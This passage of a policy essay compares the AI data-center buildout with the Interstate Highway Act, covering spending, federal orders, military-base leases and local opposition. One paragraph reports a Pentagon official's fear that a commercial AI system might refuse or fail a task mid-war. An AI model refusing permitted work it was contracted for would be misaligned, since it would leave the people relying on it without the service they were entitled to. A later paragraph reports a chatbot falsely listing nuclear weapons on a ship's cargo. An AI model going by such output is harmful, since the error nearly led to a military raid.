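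Ownership is also harder to trace than it was for the roads. Meta sold an 80 percent stake in its Hyperion data center project, which is estimated to cost about $30 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a wider shift in which technology companies rent buildings financed by property funds, infrastructure investors and private lenders. A federal guarantee could therefore protect lenders who have no role in AI, and a rule about access would have to bind the right company in a chain of owners and tenants.

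### The scale of the spending

Writers in 2026 have mostly used the interstates to show how large the AI boom is, rather than to argue for a law. The economics newsletter Apricitas describes AI investment as "dwarfing the peak" of the interstate buildout as a share of the economy.

The 1956 Act authorized $24.8 billion over 13 years, or about $1.9 billion a year. That was roughly 0.4 percent of US GDP, which was about $450 billion in 1956. Adding the states' share raises the figure to nearly 0.5 percent, and economic growth in the 1960s would lower it again. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, puts the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies at about 2 percent of US GDP in the first three months of 2026, up from 1 percent a year earlier. As a share of GDP, that is almost five times the federal authorization.

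The two percentages measure slightly different things. The companies' total includes investment outside the United States and some that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI, a research organization, counts only US spending on servers, data center buildings and networking equipment.

The highway figure also depends on what is counted. Van Nieuwerburgh puts interstate construction at 1.6 percent of GDP a year between 1956 and 1973, nearly four times the share implied by the authorization. The states' contribution is too small to explain the gap, so his figure probably includes other road building. He projects AI spending of 2.8 percent of GDP a year from 2025 through 2032, assuming the country adds 200 gigawatts of data center capacity, the upper end of what developers have announced and planned. *America's Next Great Buildout* (Barber 2026) reports his later estimate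 of 3.6 percent. By any of these measures, AI spending is at least comparable to spending on the highway program, and probably larger.

But the amount of private spending weakens the argument for federal money. Congress took twelve years to find the money for the Interstate System, whereas technology companies are already paying for data centers on a larger scale. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic lacked public credit ratings and in effect relied on the credit of the large cloud companies that supplied them. A federal guarantee would therefore do more for OpenAI than for a company like Microsoft, which can borrow cheaply on its own.

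### Public ownership or public rules

If compute is essential to national security, the government may have reason to own some of it or regulate it as a utility, instead of just helping companies build it. The 1956 Act supports this conclusion at least as well as it supports OpenAI's, since it produced publicly owned roads. But advocates of public control of compute have generally cited other precedents.

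Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) argues that if the public guarantees or subsidizes AI infrastructure, the owners should have to offer it to everyone on fair and equal terms. It cites the railroads as a precedent. In 1862 Congress began giving railroad companies public land and long-term loans. The government got low rates for its own freight, but farmers in towns with a single line could pay up to twice as much per unit of weight as shippers on longer, competitive routes. In 1887 Congress created a regulator to stop such discrimination.

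The railroads are the better precedent for data centers, because private companies owned them and charged the people who depended on them or competed with them. But equal access would be harder to arrange than Brookings suggests. Brookings describes computing capacity as something people can share "without depletion", which is true of software and data but not of chips. While one company trains a model on a set of chips, nobody else can use them, so a regulator would have to decide who has to wait.

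In November 2025, Altman wrote that it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure, provided they also received the profits. Lehane's 2026 letter asked for compute "under government control" for security missions. Neither cited the highways, but both accepted that some compute could be public. An earlier AI safety bill, California's SB 1047, would have served a wider purpose by creating a public compute cluster for researchers and start-ups. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, which he did. Salvaggio allows that the company may have objected to a state making such rules rather than to the bill's general aims.

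The usual reply is that governments build and run such systems badly. OpenAI made this case in May 2025 about the Rural Electrification Administration, a federal agency created in 1935 to bring power to the countryside. It called the agency's approach "top-down" and said, without giving details, that its failings still affected rural areas. The interstates are a counterexample, at least for construction, but they took decades to build, and AI models improve within months.

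There is some evidence that the government can run AI systems once it has the machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory, used its Venado supercomputer to run OpenAI's o3 model for security research. Lehane praised this work but called it an exception, because the government had not invested enough in similar machines elsewhere. He also warned that a single round of funding would not be enough. A public owner would need a steady source of money to keep replacing chips. The Highway Trust Fund gave the road builders such a source in 1956, but no proposal for public compute has yet identified one.

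## Data centers given a defense status by federal order

Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump both used executive orders in 2025 to help private companies build AI data centers, and one of Trump's orders sought to give some of them a defense status. An executive order directs how federal agencies use powers that Congress has already granted. It cannot create a tax or a trust fund, so none of these orders could fund data centers the way the 1956 Act funded highways.

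### Biden's order and its conditions

Biden signed the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) on January 14, six days before he left office. He told the Defense and Energy departments to each find, if possible, at least three sites that companies could lease for data centers able to train the most advanced AI models. The companies would own the centers and pay all the costs, including fair market value for the land, new transmission equipment and the government's own environmental reviews.

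Biden justified the program partly by national security, but the government's influence over the centers would have come from its position as landlord. As far as the law allowed, the leases were to require companies to:

- give the government access to AI models developed there for national security work, on terms at least as good as market rates
- cooperate with a federal institute in testing the models for security risks
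- buy enough new clean power to match the center's use hour by hour
- plan to offer computing capacity to start-ups and small firms on equal terms.

The last condition came closest to the highways' open access, but it covered only capacity that companies had not set aside for training advanced models or committed elsewhere. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, about five months before the target date for starting construction.

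### What the May 2025 order designated

Trump's order of May 23, 2025, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), deals mainly with nuclear reactors, but in section 4(a) he tells the energy secretary to "initiate the process for designating AI data centers" as "critical defense facilities, where appropriate". The designation covers centers "located at or operated in coordination with Department of Energy facilities". The power equipment they need, nuclear or otherwise, "shall be considered defense critical electric infrastructure".

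The White House's same-day fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), states that the secretary must "designate" the centers. The order itself requires only the start of a process, so it did not make any data center a critical defense facility on the day Trump signed it. The order also leaves out most of the industry, which has no connection to the Energy Department, though the loose phrase "in coordination with" might cover a commercial center elsewhere that works with a national laboratory.

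Congress created the category of defense critical electric infrastructure in December 2015, in a surface transportation act. Under the U.S. Code, the energy secretary can designate a facility that is critical to the country's defense and vulnerable to losing power from an outside supplier. The equipment that serves the facility then falls into the category, unless the facility's owner or operator owns or runs that equipment.

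The status matters in a "grid security emergency". Suppose a cyberattack disabled the power lines serving a designated data center. Once the president identified the emergency in writing, the energy secretary could, without first holding a hearing, order the local utility to take the steps needed to restore power. The order would expire within 15 days unless the president issued a new finding. The data center's owner would have to pay the full additional cost of the utility's emergency measures.

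Physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms can also count as emergencies, but an ordinary shortage of electricity cannot. The power therefore does little about AI companies' main complaint, how long it takes to get enough electricity in normal times. It does not provide money, waive permits or let the government choose a site against a town's wishes. Congress attached no power to the word "Defense" in 1956, so the 2025 label has more legal effect, but only in rare circumstances.

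The order also does not fully match the statute. It includes all the power generation that the centers need, but the statute excludes equipment that a facility's owner or operator owns or runs. A reactor that a company built for its own data center would probably fall outside the statutory definition, which an executive order cannot change.

Other parts of the order may be worth more to companies. Trump told the energy secretary to use all available legal authority to approve privately funded reactors on the department's land, with the first to operate within 30 months. He also reserved at least 20 metric tons of specially enriched uranium for private projects on that land that power AI and other infrastructure. Companies were interested in the land before a defense status was in prospect. The Energy Department had received a couple of hundred responses to an April 2025 request for information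 about building data centers on its sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *First DOE data center announcement sought within 90 days* (2025).

### Faster permits without a defense test

Trump signed the executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* on July 23, 2025. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power lines, turbines, chips and other equipment they depend on, but it doesn't give any of them a defense designation.

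A project can qualify for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries selects it. Every data center that meets the order's definition adds more than 100 megawatts, so it qualifies by size alone. The national security test can therefore matter only for related projects, such as a small equipment factory, that would not qualify otherwise.

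Trump told agencies to look for types of construction they could exempt from detailed environmental review, and to revise air and water pollution rules that affect these projects. He also told the commerce secretary to start a program of financial support, which could include loan guarantees, grants and agreements to buy a project's output. OpenAI had requested similar backstops eight months earlier. But the order provided no money for the program, and agencies can spend only what Congress appropriates.

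### Data centers on military bases

The July order also told the defense secretary to lease land on bases to qualifying projects. The Air Force asked for proposals that October. In March 2026 the Army conditionally chose two companies, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Carlyle, an investment firm, would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and CyrusOne, a data center company, on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The announcement opened exclusive negotiations and said the deal was "not yet final". The Army expected operations to begin at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027 and at Dugway in 2029.

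By December 2026 Carlyle had a lease at Fort Bliss, but the data center there was still only planned, according to In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*. Most of the other base projects remained proposals.

The Army was meanwhile looking for more sites. In April, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reported preparations at up to four bases. In November, the Army offered land at nine bases, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). The lease lengths in the table for the first two Army sites come from *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

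| | Air Force offer, October 2025 | First Army projects, March 2026 | Army offer, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases | Arnold, Edwards, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst, Davis-Monthan, Robins | Fort Bliss, Dugway | Lewis-McChord, Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy, Fort Rucker, Pine Bluff, Blue Grass, Tooele, Sierra |
| Length of lease | "Long-term" | 50 years | 25 years, with possible extension |
| Stage in late 2026 | Proposals | Companies chosen, lease reported at Fort Bliss | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

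Data centers on Air Force bases "will primarily support commercial use," according to the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. The Air Force does not expect, require or guarantee its own use of the computing. A military customer would have to negotiate a separate agreement, like any other client. The Air Force will take payment for the land in cash or in kind. If a developer builds a dedicated power source, the Air Force also wants the first chance to buy that power during a grid outage. If possible, it will move the base fence so that the data center is outside the secure area.

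The Army describes its first two projects as commercial too, but expects them to "enhance computational capability for the warfighter". 李's Chinese-language article *以土地换算力* ("Land for computing power"), drawing on a Financial Times report, states that the Army would receive computing capacity in return for the land. The final leases would determine the amount of capacity and any security standards for the machines.

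Under its November offer, the Army prefers a power plant combined with a data center and will consider a power plant alone, but it will reject a data center alone (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). Developers must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). These terms suggest that the Army wants reliable power at the nine bases more than it wants compute.

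### Military need and commercial data centers

David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, argued in the Washington Post in May 2026 that data centers are a national security priority. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) summarizes his argument that modern forces depend on collecting and processing enormous amounts of data faster than the enemy can, and on training AI with that data. Deptula warned that a shortage of storage and computing capacity "could be catastrophic".

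There is good evidence that the armed forces need compute. Ma reports that AI-powered software helped the United States and Israel strike thousands of targets in the opening days of the war with Iran. The Defense Department requested close to $30 billion for fiscal year 2027 to buy AI supercomputers and modernize the infrastructure behind them, according to DefenseScoop. Ukraine's increasingly autonomous drones, which Deptula also cited, are weaker evidence because a drone that steers itself in combat relies on its onboard chips, although training its software may take a data center.

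But more computing does not guarantee better decisions. Wilkins writes that officials' reliance on AI during the Iran war led to a strike on an elementary school that killed more than a hundred people. In another case, military leaders almost sent a team to seize a Chinese cargo ship because a chatbot had falsely reported nuclear weapons on the ship's cargo list. These failures count against Deptula's assumption that the side that decides faster will win, though they do not refute his claim that the military needs compute.

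Calling commercial data centers in general defense assets is a broader claim. Deptula's best evidence for it is that Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the Middle East at the start of the war, so an enemy considered them worth hitting. The armed forces also buy AI software from private companies, and some of it presumably runs in commercial data centers. In a long war, spare commercial capacity might be useful, as civilian trucks and factories have been.

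The Air Force's terms are the strongest objection to this wider claim. If data centers on its own land do not have to do military work, it is hard to see why an ordinary center elsewhere should count as a defense asset. The Air Force could have reserved some capacity for emergencies in exchange for the land, but it asked for electricity instead. Biden's order would have required companies on federal sites to give the government access to their models, and Trump removed that requirement. The Iranian attack is as good a reason to protect existing centers as to build new ones.

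Access can also matter more than capacity. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering, recalled fearing during a dispute with Anthropic over its terms of use that the company's software might fail or refuse a task in the middle of a war. More commercial data centers would not have reduced that risk, but a better contract or a system under government control might have. The Pentagon's request for its own supercomputers addresses the problem more directly than the leases do.

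### Defense and the freeway revolts

Even a weak defense argument could help developers if it overcame local resistance. Within a few years of the 1956 Act, residents of many cities began to fight planned expressways. *Interstates and the Cities*, a history of these "freeway revolts", traces the first to San Francisco in the late 1950s. By the late 1960s opponents had forced officials to postpone, cancel or move some of the roads, even though the network had "Defense" in its name.

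It is unclear how often officials answered protesters with explicit defense arguments. In the program's early years, state highway officials were advised not to compromise with local opponents of an Interstate segment because the program had special national importance. That importance could include defense, but it could equally mean traffic or the economy. According to the Federal Highway Administration, President John F. Kennedy responded to the effects on cities by telling his officials to coordinate freeways with urban renewal and by encouraging legislation to help displaced families.

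Interstate H-3 in Hawaii is a better test because its military purpose was unusually clear. Chief Judge Samuel King's 1982 ruling, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, described it as a proposed "Interstate Defense Highway" that would connect a Marine air station with the Pearl Harbor naval base and an Air Force base. In 1972, environmental groups had sued to stop it, relying partly on a federal law that bars highways from using public parkland unless there is no reasonable alternative.

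The Ninth Circuit blocked the central section in 1976 because officials had not complied with the parkland law. The state moved the route north, and the court blocked it again in 1984 because officials had not shown that they had to build beside another park. Work resumed only after Congress passed a law in 1986 ordering the transportation secretary to approve the road "notwithstanding" the parkland rules. The court upheld that law in *Stop H-3 Association v. Dole* (1989), which also recounts this history.

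Hawaii's governor had asked for the exemption when the state looked likely to lose in court, according to the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Legislative Process*. The state and its members of Congress argued that the road would take no land from the park and that the public supported it. Honolulu's city government opposed the exemption, and Senator Robert Stafford of Vermont worried about the precedent. An early version of the exemption would have overridden all other federal law, but the final one covered only the parkland rules, and officials still had to complete an environmental review. The road's military purpose may have influenced some votes, but it had not been enough to get the road past the courts, and the builders needed an explicit exemption from Congress.

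### Opposition to data centers in 2026

Data centers now face opposition on a similar or larger scale. In an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania poll reported by Cook, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area, and people under 30 were the most opposed. In the November elections, voters in ten states approved 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centers, according to In These Times.

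Some officials answer this opposition with security arguments. In April 2026 Governor Spencer Cox of Utah said that every state was obliged to allow such data centers, because refusing them would "let China win". His appeal to other states and to his own residents had no legal force. Neither of Trump's two orders contains a clause that overrides state or local law, so a county that can refuse a data center on private land can still do so.

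On military bases, by contrast, local leaders may be unable to stop data centers, according to WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026). This is due more to federal ownership of the land than to any defense label, since local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own property. Near Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska, one potential site includes a military recreation area that local families use.

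Communities may keep some influence over a data center on a military base because it needs water and electricity from outside. The Air Force requires developers to show how they would protect the supply and price of both for their neighbors. A project that generates its own power, as the Army prefers, would depend less on the local utility, so its neighbors would have less bargaining power.

Congress could impose limits that local governments cannot, but in 2026 its committees were cautious. The House Armed Services Committee rejected Democratic data center amendments to its annual defense policy bill (E&E News, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). In June the House Appropriations Committee rejected another Democratic amendment, which would have triggered an investigation. But it added language to the defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of data centers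 proposed on bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).
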